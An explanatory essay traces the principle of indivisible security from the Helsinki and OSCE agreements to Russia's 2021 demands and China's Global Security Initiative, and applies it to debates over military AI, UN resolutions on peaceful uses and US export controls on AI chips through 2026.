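# Indivisible security and China's security doctrine in debates over AI arms control

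## Where the principle comes from and how China adopted it

Indivisible security is the principle that each state's security depends on the security of others, so no state should strengthen its own at their expense. Diplomats from East and West brought the phrase into European agreements during the Cold War and gave it most of its present meaning in the 1990s. Russia invoked the principle against NATO enlargement shortly before launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Two months later, President Xi Jinping adopted it for the Global Security Initiative (GSI), China's programme for international security. Chinese diplomats now draw on related ideas when they discuss military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and American limits on the sale of advanced computer chips.

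The principle combines a description with a rule. The description is that insecurity spreads, and no country stays safe for long among frightened neighbours. The rule is that a state must not make itself safer by making another state less safe. A government can accept the description and still reject the rule, or at least dispute what counts as breaking it. For seventeen years the European agreements contained only the description.

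### The European agreements

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) was a Cold War forum in which 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated over borders, military activity, trade and human rights. In the CSCE's *Final Act*, signed in Helsinki in 1975, these states recognised "the indivisibility of security in Europe". The phrase appears in a preamble and creates no duty. The *Final Act*'s military chapter lists respect for "the security interests of all States" among the considerations that should guide their work on disarmament. Neither passage commits the states not to gain security at others' expense.

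That promise first appeared in 1992, though diplomats and commentators often date it to Helsinki in 1975. Graef and Kühn, two arms control researchers in Hamburg, reach the same conclusion in *A Letter from Moscow* (2022). They write that in the 1970s Western governments took indivisibility to mean above all that human rights also applied inside the Eastern bloc, while Moscow read the *Final Act* as recognition of its power and territorial influence. When the Cold War ended, the participating states declared in the CSCE's *Charter of Paris for a New Europe* (1990) that "security is indivisible" and that the security of each was inseparable from that of the rest, but they still made no pledge about gains at others' expense.

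The pledge came two years later, in the CSCE's *Helsinki Document 1992*. The shared place name may explain the mistaken date. War had returned to Europe, and the leaders declared that no state in their community would "strengthen its security at the expense of the security of other States". In the next sentence, they addressed this message to states that used or threatened force in violation of their commitments. They were not targeting alliances, since earlier in the declaration they had described NATO as an essential transatlantic link. They also called for foreign troops, which Russia had inherited from the Soviet Union, to be withdrawn from the Baltic states.

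Governments then repeated the pledge in the CSCE's *Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security* (1994). After the conference became a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), they included the pledge in its *Charter for European Security* (1999), adopted in Istanbul, and its *Astana Commemorative Declaration* (2010).

| Agreement | Indivisibility of security | Pledge not to gain at others' expense | Freedom to choose alliances |
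|---|---|---|---|
| CSCE, Helsinki 1975 | Yes, "in Europe" | No | Yes |
| CSCE, Paris 1990 | Yes | No | Yes, as "security arrangements" |
| CSCE, Helsinki 1992 | Yes | Yes | Only by reaffirming the 1975 principles |
| CSCE, Budapest 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OSCE, Istanbul 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the same paragraph as the pledge |
| OSCE, Astana 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the same paragraph as the pledge |

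The freedom to choose alliances is older than the pledge not to strengthen one's own security at the expense of others. In the 1975 *Final Act*, the participating states affirmed each other's right "to be or not to be a party to treaties of alliance", along with a right to neutrality. The eighth paragraph of the OSCE's Istanbul charter combines the two commitments. Each state may choose or change its security arrangements, including alliances, "as they evolve", and must respect the same right in the others. No state will strengthen its security at the expense of the rest or treat any part of the region as its sphere of influence. The paragraph does not rank these commitments or make one conditional on another. Under the *Final Act*, however, states should interpret each of its ten principles in the light of the others. If the same approach holds for the Istanbul paragraph, the pledge does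 not cancel the freedom to join an alliance, but a state that joins one must still take the pledge into account.

None of this is treaty law. The 1975 *Final Act* states that it is not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires member states to register their treaties with the United Nations. The 1994 CSCE code describes its provisions as "politically binding" and states that it is not eligible either. A government that breaks such a promise damages its reputation and loses the trust of its neighbours, but no court can order it to comply. The code does require each participating state to clarify, at the request of any other, how it is carrying out its commitments.

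States could also agree on the wording while disputing each other's conduct. Moldova joined the consensus on the OSCE declaration at Astana in 2010 but attached a statement demanding that Russia finish withdrawing its forces from Moldovan territory.

### Russia's reading and the Western reply

Russian governments have cited the principle since the 1990s to criticise NATO's enlargement and its military activity near Russia's borders. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) traces this history in *Contested Interpretations of the Indivisibility of Security* (2022). In December 2021, with Russian troops massing near Ukraine, Moscow sent Washington and NATO two draft treaties based on the principle. The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), a Washington translation service, reproduced both drafts and the leaked Western replies in *Confidential NATO, U.S. Responses To Russian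 Demand For Security Guarantees* (2022).

Article 1 of Russia's draft agreement with NATO repeated the OSCE pledge almost word for word. It would also have barred the parties from creating situations that "could be perceived as a threat" to another's national security. Later articles would have barred NATO from admitting new members, including Ukraine, and its older members from keeping forces in eastern Europe beyond those stationed there in May 1997. Russia was thus proposing to make a political promise legally binding and to widen it. Because the test was what a state perceived, the state that complained would also have decided whether a breach had occurred.

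In a letter to Western governments, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov argued that the Istanbul paragraph "directly conditions" the freedom to choose alliances on the pledge, and that Western governments quoted the freedom and left out the rest. He asked each government how it meant to honour its obligation. The German monthly *Blätter* published the letter as *Die westlichen Länder nehmen sich nur die für sie passenden Elemente heraus* (2022) ("The Western countries pick out only the elements that suit them").

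Lavrov is partly right. The pledge exists, Western leaders signed it three times after 1992, and the Paris charter lacks it, as he said. But the word "conditions" is his own. The Istanbul text places the two commitments side by side and makes neither depend on the other. He also wrote that under the CSCE's 1994 code states choose their arrangements, "including membership in alliances", while bearing in mind the legitimate security concerns of others. In the code, the wording about others' concerns is in a clause on security interests and arrangements in general. The right to join alliances follows in a separate clause without it. Even if that wording applied to alliances, a duty to bear a neighbour's concerns in mind would not give that neighbour a veto.

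Western governments answered by invoking states' freedom to choose their own security arrangements. NATO's members reaffirmed their open-door policy and called on Russia to withdraw its troops from Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova. The US government offered to discuss how each side understood indivisible security, but maintained that the concept "cannot be viewed in isolation" from the other OSCE commitments (quoted in Graef and Kühn). Lavrov had accused Western representatives of avoiding any reference to Istanbul and Astana, but in the replies that MEMRI published, NATO cited the Istanbul charter and Washington cited the Astana declaration. On 10 February, the European Union's diplomatic service announced that the EU had sent Lavrov one joint answer on behalf of all 27 members (EEAS 2022, *Russia*).

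PISM, based in a NATO country that borders Russia, rejects Moscow's argument. It argues that a state's freedom to shape its own defence follows from sovereignty, so enlargement alone cannot breach the principle. NATO had also limited its deployments on new members' territory in 1997 with Russian perceptions in mind, and Russia's own aggression had driven its neighbours to seek protection. Graef and Kühn are more critical of the West. They agree that Moscow was seeking a veto and that it left out human rights and the ban on the use of force. But in their view indivisible security had become real only for NATO and EU members, and Western governments wrote as though nothing had changed in twenty years. NATO had even applied the phrase to itself, referring in its 2010 strategy to "the indivisible security of the Alliance".

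Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, conduct that the 1992 pledge had condemned. According to VOV World, the international service of Vietnamese state radio, Lavrov has since insisted that any agreement on security guarantees for Ukraine must include the principle of indivisible security.

### China's route to the same words

China took no part in these negotiations and is not among the OSCE's 57 participating states. The pledge binds only those states, in their dealings with one another. China came to use similar language through its long-standing objection to American alliances in Asia.

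In the second half of the 1990s, Chinese officials began to promote the New Security Concept. The United States was then renewing its defence ties with Japan, NATO was preparing to admit former members of the Soviet bloc, and American politicians were pressing for missile defences. President Jiang Zemin gave the concept its best-known statement on 26 March 1999, two days after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. He was speaking to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the main standing forum for arms control negotiations, which linked the concept to arms control early on. Jiang argued that military alliances and arms build-ups could not produce lasting security, and said it should be based on mutual trust, mutual benefit, equality and cooperation. He also warned that strong states might use disarmament to control weak ones and lock in their own advantage.

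In 2002 China submitted a position paper on the concept to the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue for Asia and the Pacific. The paper described mutual benefit as a country's duty, while pursuing its own security, to respect other countries' security interests and help create the conditions for their safety. This is close in substance to the European pledge, though the paper emphasizes dialogue and trade.

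China had endorsed the pledge itself by 2011. In the *Astana Declaration of the 10th Anniversary of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation*, the leaders of China, Russia and four Central Asian states rejected attempts to ensure one's own security "at the expense of others'". The OSCE had held a summit in the same city six months earlier, and all of the six states except China belonged to it. China's partners may well have brought the wording from the OSCE.

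Xi Jinping restated the doctrine in Shanghai in May 2014, at a summit of the Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia. He called for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security", a formula that Chinese officials have repeated ever since. "Common" meant security for every country, "comprehensive" covered threats beyond the military, "cooperative" called for dialogue, and "sustainable" tied security to economic development. Xi said that no country should seek absolute security at the expense of others. Chinese diplomats use "absolute security" to mean a state's attempt to be safe from every threat while leaving others exposed. Xi added that strengthening military alliances aimed at third parties did not serve common security.

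The Chinese and Russian lines met in early February 2022, when Xi and President Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement in Beijing. They opposed further NATO enlargement, and China expressed sympathy and support for Russia's proposed security guarantees. On 21 April, eight weeks into the invasion, Xi announced the GSI in a speech to the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China. He set out six commitments:

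- to common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security;
- to the sovereignty and territorial integrity of all countries;
- to the purposes and principles of the UN Charter;
- to taking every country's legitimate security concerns seriously;
- to settling disputes peacefully through dialogue;
- to maintaining security in both traditional and non-traditional fields.

Indivisible security comes under the fourth. The sequence suggests that Beijing took the term from the dispute over Ukraine and attached it to ideas it already held.

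China's foreign ministry published a concept paper on the GSI in February 2023, which also has lines on AI, sanctions and the peaceful uses of technology. The paper keeps the six commitments and names four pairs that it treats as indivisible. The pairing of individual with common security restates the European idea. The pairing of traditional with non-traditional security extends that idea from armies to dangers such as terrorism, cyberattacks and disease. The pairing of security rights with security obligations resembles Lavrov's argument that a state may not claim the freedom without accepting the duty. The pairing of security with development is the broadest, because it lets a government present a measure that slows a country's economy as a harm to that country's security. OSCE states had also linked security to economic cooperation, but they linked it to human rights as well, which appear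 in none of the four Chinese pairs.

The GSI also leaves out the freedom to choose alliances. In 1975 the CSCE states listed that freedom in the same principle as each country's right to choose its own political, social and economic system. The GSI upholds the right to choose a social system and a path of development, and it rejects bloc confrontation, but it neither affirms nor denies a right to join an alliance. A defender of the GSI could derive that right from its commitment to sovereignty, and China itself has had a mutual defence treaty with North Korea since 1961. Still, the omission changes how the principle works. Under the OSCE agreements, a country that objects to its neighbour's alliance must reckon with the neighbour's express right to have one, which the GSI does not include.

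### Security dilemmas, arms control and chips

Indivisible security addresses what international relations theory calls the security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, others cannot be sure that those steps are defensive, and they arm in response, so everyone may end up less safe although nobody planned an attack. The dilemma is worst where defensive and offensive preparations look alike. This is the case for much of AI, since people can use the same model to find software flaws whether they intend to repair them or exploit them. Although the theory explains these spirals without assigning blame, a government that invokes indivisible security usually blames whichever side it thinks moved first.

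AI arms control means agreed limits on developing, deploying or using AI for military purposes, or on dangerous AI more broadly. Such limits might cover weapons that select targets without a human decision, the use of AI in nuclear command, or the training of the most powerful models. Software is easy to copy and hide, so compliance is much harder to check than it was for missiles, which inspectors could count in their silos.

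Export controls require a government licence to sell or transfer certain goods or technology abroad. A government can impose them without the consent of the country they affect. They matter to AI because developers train advanced models on many thousands of specialised chips running in parallel, often for months, and need more chips to serve the finished models to users. Better chips do more of this work per hour and per unit of electricity. Few companies can design or manufacture the best ones, so a government with authority over those companies can slow a rival's progress in a way that it could not by trying to restrict ideas or code.

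The states that adopted the pledge in 1992 saw no conflict between it and export controls. In the same CSCE declaration, they called effective controls on weapons and "other sensitive goods and technologies" a pressing need and promised to cooperate on them more closely. But in the 1975 CSCE act, they had promised not to use economic coercion to subordinate another state's sovereign rights to their own interests. Governments can therefore cite the Helsinki agreements either to defend a chip ban as non-proliferation or to condemn it as coercion.

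## China's case: equal security and equal access to AI

China never signed the Helsinki agreements, so its officials base their case against chip bans on their own policy papers and on UN General Assembly resolutions. Their argument, spread over several documents, is roughly that no country can be safe while others feel threatened, so a country that seeks decisive superiority in AI makes the others less safe. They argue that withholding advanced chips from other countries supports this pursuit and also holds back those countries' economies. They also say that a handful of allies have no authority to write rules for the rest of the world. They conclude that AI should come under the UN, with an equal right for every country to develop it.

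### Why one country's lead alarms the others

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the earliest of the papers, *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), in December of that year, four months before Xi announced the GSI. The ministry submitted it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper asked countries, "especially major countries", to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It warned of miscalculation, loss of trust between rivals, escalation and damage to the strategic balance. It also opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty or territorial security.

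The ministry did not explain how a lead in AI would upset the strategic balance, but nuclear deterrence is a clear example. Suppose one country's AI became good enough at reading satellite and sonar data to find a rival's mobile missiles and submarines. That country might hope to destroy most of them in a first strike and shoot down any missiles the rival still managed to launch. The rival would fear such a strike even if no one planned it. It could respond by building more missiles or by preparing to launch them at the first sign of attack, and a false alarm could then start a war that neither side wanted. Much of the strength of the Chinese argument comes from this security dilemma, in which the leading country also ends up less safe.

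The problem is acute for China because of its declared nuclear policy. Beijing promises never to use nuclear weapons first and says it keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires. That policy works only if enough missiles survive an attack to strike back. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a State Council Information Office white paper, restates both positions. It also lists military AI, along with missile defence, among the developments that are changing the balance between offence and defence.

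In April 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated its request in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN, which had asked governments for their views on military AI. The submission urged all countries to refrain from "seeking absolute military advantage through AI" and from "undermining the legitimate security interests of others". This is close to the pledge that CSCE states made in 1992, but narrower. The CSCE pledge covers any gain at others' expense, while the ministry objected only to an "absolute" advantage and protected only "legitimate" interests, without defining either word. It also accepted that countries would keep strengthening their "legitimate defense capabilities". A government could therefore build a long lead in military AI and still claim that it had complied.

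The ministry was more specific about the weapons. In 2021 it wanted people to be able to suspend an AI weapon at any time, and it asked governments to restrict the military use of data and to avoid deploying immature systems that could do serious harm. In both papers it said that a human must bear final responsibility. But it proposed no cap on military AI and no way for one country to inspect another's.

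The accusation behind these requests appears in the 2025 white paper, which says that "a certain country" seeks "absolute strategic superiority" by expanding its forces, provoking confrontation between blocs and placing intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific. This refers to the United States, which the paper names elsewhere when it compares defence budgets. But the charge is about armaments in general. The passage on military AI accuses no particular country of seeking superiority, and says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". Readers have to infer that the United States also seeks superiority through AI.

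### Chips and the right to develop

Export controls are the best evidence for that missing step. The same chips can train a model that picks out military targets and a model that reads medical scans, so a rule based on a chip's performance restricts both. A government that uses such a rule to slow a rival's army must also slow its hospitals, universities and companies. If the controls succeed, the rival falls behind in nearly everything that depends on computing and can't buy the chips it needs to catch up. Even if the government imposing the controls considers them purely defensive, the rival has grounds to see them as an attempt to keep it permanently weaker.

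Chinese officials state the economic half of this argument most fully in the foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The initiative says that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress, and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is a UN term for sanctions and similar pressure that a state applies without the Security Council's authority. The initiative does not mention chips, but they are the part of that supply chain that governments have restricted most heavily.

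An equal right to develop AI could mean that no government may stop another country from building AI with its own people and materials. Export controls do not obviously violate that right, since a state that refuses to sell its own products leaves other countries free to make them. The right could also mean that countries with the technology must let others buy it, which is a much larger claim. The ministry's objection to "technological monopolies" suggests that it is making this larger claim. The practical argument for it is that if the few governments with authority over the leading chipmakers forbid chip sales, countries without the best chips can do little with a right to develop AI for years to come.

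The GSI links economic harm to security by pairing security with development. In *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), the foreign ministry criticised "unilateral sanctions and long-arm jurisdiction". Long-arm jurisdiction is the Chinese name for applying one country's law to people and companies abroad, as American chip rules do when they cover goods made elsewhere with American technology. The ministry also called for international governance of AI and for action on the General Assembly's resolution on peaceful uses. The paper contains all the parts of the argument, but the ministry did not connect them. Its complaint about sanctions appears in a passage on settling disputes, and its paragraph on AI covers risks and common standards without mentioning chips or sanctions.

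The 2025 white paper links equal security and equal access more closely. It says a few countries with a "small yard with high fences" mentality were cutting supply chains and restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology "in the name of nonproliferation". American officials had used the yard-and-fence metaphor to describe strict controls on a narrow range of technology. The complaint appears in a passage on the erosion of arms control, next to withdrawals from treaties. The passage on military AI also calls for an end to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", as the ministry had done in similar words in 2021.

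If access to technology belongs on the arms control agenda, China can ask for it in the same negotiation in which others ask for restraint on weapons. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that Sun Xiaobo, a senior Chinese arms control official, again paired the two subjects at the UN in October 2026, calling for stronger multilateral arms control and more cooperation on the peaceful use of technology.

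### Rules made by a few

The white paper argues that rules drawn up by "certain country blocs" cannot replace norms that all countries accept, much less justify sanctions against others. This objection clearly applies to chip controls, because the countries they affect had no vote on them. Wider agreement would also have practical benefits. Someone can train or misuse a dangerous model in any country with enough computing power, so limits that only allies observe leave gaps. Governments also tend to comply more willingly with rules they helped to write.

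In the 2023 initiative, the foreign ministry supported discussions within the UN on "an international institution to govern AI". It wanted developing countries to have more say and to get help building their own capacity, and it wanted decisions to be made by consensus. The ministry did not specify the institution's powers or propose that it license models, inspect data centres or punish violations. Consensus would protect small states from large ones by letting any participant block a rule, but the United States and China could also block rules that every other country supported.

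A vote in November 2026 showed that governments are far from such a consensus. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural, so the 57 votes against should not all be counted as opposition to UN involvement in AI. Cuba demanded a meaningful role for developing countries in creating the technology and setting its rules, which is also Beijing's position.

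If a group of allies cannot bind China without its consent, a majority in the General Assembly cannot bind the allies without theirs. China's demand for consent therefore leads to negotiation, but it does not show which rules should apply until negotiations succeed.

### Where the phrase "indivisible security" appears

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* uses the 2014 formula, asking countries to commit to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", and never uses the phrase "indivisible security". The foreign ministry's 2021 position paper and April 2025 submission use the same formula and also omit the phrase, although all three papers deal directly with AI.

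Chinese officials did refer to indivisible security in two broader documents. In the GSI concept paper, they called humanity "an indivisible security community" and upheld indivisible security as a principle. In the 2025 white paper, they repeated the description of humanity in the section on general arms control policy, two sections before the one on AI. They introduced that policy as the basis for all of China's arms control, so it is reasonable to conclude that they meant it to cover AI. But they did not write that chip controls or American AI programmes violate indivisible security, and analysts who attribute that claim to them are inferring it.

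Chinese spokespeople use different terms when reporters ask about chips. On 4 December 2026 a Reuters correspondent asked about Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who had told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party threatened American security but that companies should still be free to sell older chips to China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that China opposed drawing lines by ideology and stretching the idea of security to cover trade and technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published his answer in *2026年12月4日外交部发言人郭嘉昆主持例行记者会* (2026) ("Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun's regular press conference of 4 December 2026"). The ministry had made the same two objections in its 2021 position paper.

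This vocabulary suits the dispute over chips. To object under indivisible security, China would have to show that American controls make it less safe. Accusing Washington of having "overstretched" national security is simpler, because Washington then has to show that its controls concern security at all.

### The resolution on peaceful uses

China's main effort to turn its objection to export controls into an international norm is a resolution on "peaceful uses", the arms control term for civilian uses of technology that also has military ones. China first brought the resolution to the UN General Assembly in 2021, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised it in *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024). The resolution calls on states not to let measures against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons hamper civilian cooperation,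 to drop any restrictions incompatible with their international obligations, and to continue the discussion at the UN, where developing countries have a voice. It also affirms that all states have an inalienable right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes.

Those words come from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, where they are part of a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they keep their right to civilian nuclear energy. China wants to loosen the connection between that right and those obligations. The ministry wrote in 2024 that the right to peaceful uses is "not a byproduct of fulfilling the non-proliferation obligations", and derived it instead from every country's right to development.

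The difference matters for AI because no comparable treaty exists. If access to technology depends on a bargain, a country could claim advanced chips only after accepting limits on its military AI and some means of checking them. If access is a right that exists before any bargain, the country can claim the chips now. Beijing's position is closer to the second reading, although it acknowledges in its papers that AI has both civilian and military uses.

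The ministry also replied to objections it attributed to "a certain country". That country had pointed out that its export controls affected less than one percent of world trade and that it refused only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The ministry answered that this one percent contained the most advanced equipment, which poorer countries need to catch up, and that most of the refused applications came from developing countries. The first reply is strong, because a small share of trade can include nearly all of the technology that matters, but the ministry gave no figures for the second.

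The ministry also cited commitments by the supplier countries. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, say they do not direct it against any state or group of states. The ministry said the United States, by contrast, wanted to revive CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Washington and its allies coordinated embargoes on communist countries. It argued that a control regime aimed at a bloc would destroy the broader existing regimes.

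Yet the ministry conceded that states have the sovereign right to control dual-use exports "as necessary" and wrote that the resolution had never denied this. So China accepts some controls, and the dispute is over which ones are "undue". The resolution offers little guidance on that. Its request about restrictions covers only those that conflict with obligations a state has already accepted, and no arms control treaty obliges a government to let its companies sell AI chips to a rival. World Trade Organization rules do limit export bans, but they make exceptions for essential security interests. Washington could therefore accept the request in full and still argue that its chip controls comply.

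The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* in 2021 by 78 votes to 53, and support has grown since. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so the votes mainly measure political support.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
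| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

Between 2021 and 2024 the resolution gained 27 votes in favour, while the number against stayed the same. Most of the gain came from higher attendance, since 19 more countries took part and abstentions fell by only eight. Support rose from about two in five of the Assembly's 193 members to slightly more than half. The white paper calls the later results an "overwhelming majority", which is too strong for a margin of two to one with a quarter of the membership opposed. Still, Beijing can fairly say that more governments support its text than reject it, and that its support has grown.

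China brought the resolution back in 2026. After the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it, spokeswoman Mao Ning called carrying it out a priority of the GSI, as Yicai reported in *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) ("Foreign ministry: China's resolution on the peaceful use of technology wins broad international support"). The full Assembly adopted it for the fourth time on 4 December, Beijing time. Guo said it had again passed with a high vote but gave no count. The ministry had not mentioned AI or chips when it summarised the resolution two years earlier, but Guo now presented it as a response to the gap between rich and poor countries, which was widening as AI advanced. He also said that abusing export controls to build a "technological iron curtain" had no popular support.

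## The case against: why Washington and other critics reject the argument

Washington defends its chip controls by arguing that advanced chips strengthen China's armed forces, that sellers cannot reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones, and that no country has a duty to equip a rival. Other critics object to the doctrine itself, arguing that nobody judges which security concerns are legitimate, that the Global Security Initiative (GSI) binds no one, and that China does not follow the principle of indivisible security with its own neighbours.

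### Chips and military power

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export licensing office, issued the main controls in October 2022 and gave its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The same reasoning extends to cyber operations, since attackers can use a capable model to search for software flaws.

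The bureau acknowledged that chips also serve health care, transport and communications. But its older controls on Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes generally applied only when the person knew of the forbidden use. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, made it harder to know how a buyer would use the chips. A university might buy them for climate research and later share them with weapons designers without the seller ever finding out. The bureau therefore restricted chips by their performance, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. For most licence applications it set a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse unless they see strong reason to approve. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, wrote more bluntly in *Foreign Affairs* that China has "no meaningful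 separation between the military and civilian realms".

Indivisible security can even support the American refusal to supply China with chips. If those chips improve the missiles that China aims at American forces, China becomes safer by making the United States less safe, which the principle forbids.

Chinese officials answer with their usual complaint that Washington stretches the idea of national security too far. Foreign Minister Wang Yi wrote in a 2022 essay that Washington does this to "hold back economic and technological advances by other countries" (quoted in Fravel 2024).

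The 2022 rule gives Beijing some support on that point. The bureau wanted to limit China's ability to make advanced chips as well as buy them. It restricted manufacturing equipment, required licences for Americans who helped Chinese factories produce such chips, and covered some goods made abroad. These measures go well beyond declining to sell one's own products. The bureau also cited an intelligence assessment that China was building a "more survivable" nuclear force. China's no-first-use policy depends on such a force, so Beijing could read the passage as a sign that Washington would prefer a vulnerable one. According to the same assessment, however, China would at least double its stockpile within a decade and keep its missiles on higher alert, which would worry any rival.

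### How large a lead

Three weeks before the rule took effect, Jake Sullivan told a technology conference that the United States had changed its goal (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). It had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. It now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, he said, because so much else depends on them. He added that the sanctions on Russia had shown export controls could also "impose costs on adversaries" and weaken them on the battlefield over time.

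Sullivan considered this defensive. He described a competitor determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit. If he was right that better computing speeds up research in nearly every field, a small lead could disappear quickly.

Sullivan's goal of a technological lead "as large as possible" has no stopping point. The November 2025 white paper charges that Washington seeks "absolute strategic superiority", and his remarks are the best evidence for applying that charge to AI. A technological lead is not the same as safety from every threat, but Chinese military planners can hardly count on the difference. Lamb (2022), a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, replied by blaming a "Cold War mentality" for American strategy and calling it a "recipe for global disorder". CGTN presented this as his own opinion, so it is not an official answer.

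### What the January 2026 rule changed

In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, to "approved customers" in China. He added that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", as the German broadcaster DW reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials would now review applications for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance case by case, provided that exporters certified, among other things, that:

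- American customers would face no delays and lose no manufacturing capacity;
- the total computing power of each chip model sold to China and Macau would be at most half of what American customers had received;
- no military or military-intelligence user would receive the chips or get remote access to them;
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from every shipment.

More powerful chips stayed under the presumption of denial. So did H200s that a Chinese company wanted for a data centre outside China.

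The easing makes it hard to argue that the controls are purely about security. Its first condition protects American customers' supply. Trump also put a 25 percent tariff on H200-class chips under national security powers, according to Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026). Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan, but they must be tested in laboratories in the United States, so the government can collect the tariff when they pass through on their way to China. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is at least partly an industrial aim.

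The choice of buyers also raises doubts. Officials approved the sale of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Some of the approved chips were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies. The export rule defines military users separately, so the approvals did not necessarily break it. But in 2022 the government had justified broad controls by saying that civilian and military uses were hard to tell apart. Either officials have become better at telling them apart, or they have accepted more risk. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) lends some support to the second explanation. It relayed a report that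 Kessler had pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

The administration defends selling these chips by saying they are generations behind the latest technology, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported. A chip can become less sensitive as better ones appear, so selling it later does not prove that the original ban was a pretext. In the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed maintaining American "technological superiority" as an objective and said the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This approach is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned.

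Many members of Congress still hold the stricter view. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill restricting chip exports (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Two months later, the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said that advanced chips "shape decision-making around how nuclear weapons are used" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

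The claim that Washington aims at total denial is weaker. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). By then Beijing was also restricting imports. It had admitted the first H200s only in August, under its own case-by-case licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

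Beijing restricted the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The restriction is reasonable for a buyer whose supplier can stop selling at any time, but it weakens the complaint that Washington alone keeps these chips from Chinese companies. China's stronger objection is that Washington still decides how far behind China should be, and the January rule does not address it.

### No judge of legitimate concerns

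Under the GSI, governments should respect one another's "legitimate security concerns", but it does not specify who decides which concerns qualify. Fravel sees a contradiction between this principle and the goal of common security. One government's legitimate concern may look like a threat to another, and in a territorial dispute both may sincerely claim the same land. He concludes that Beijing may often use the idea to put its own interests, or its partners', above those of others.

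Suppose Japan feared Chinese missiles and invited the United States to station more missile defences there. Beijing could call the deployment a gain at China's expense, and Tokyo could say the same of China's missiles. Treating Beijing's objection as decisive would give China a veto over Japan's alliance, but if Tokyo's answer were decisive, the principle would not restrain Japan at all. The European agreements at least affirm the freedom to choose alliances alongside the pledge. Chips present the same difficulty, since China says losing them makes it less secure and Washington says selling them makes America less secure.

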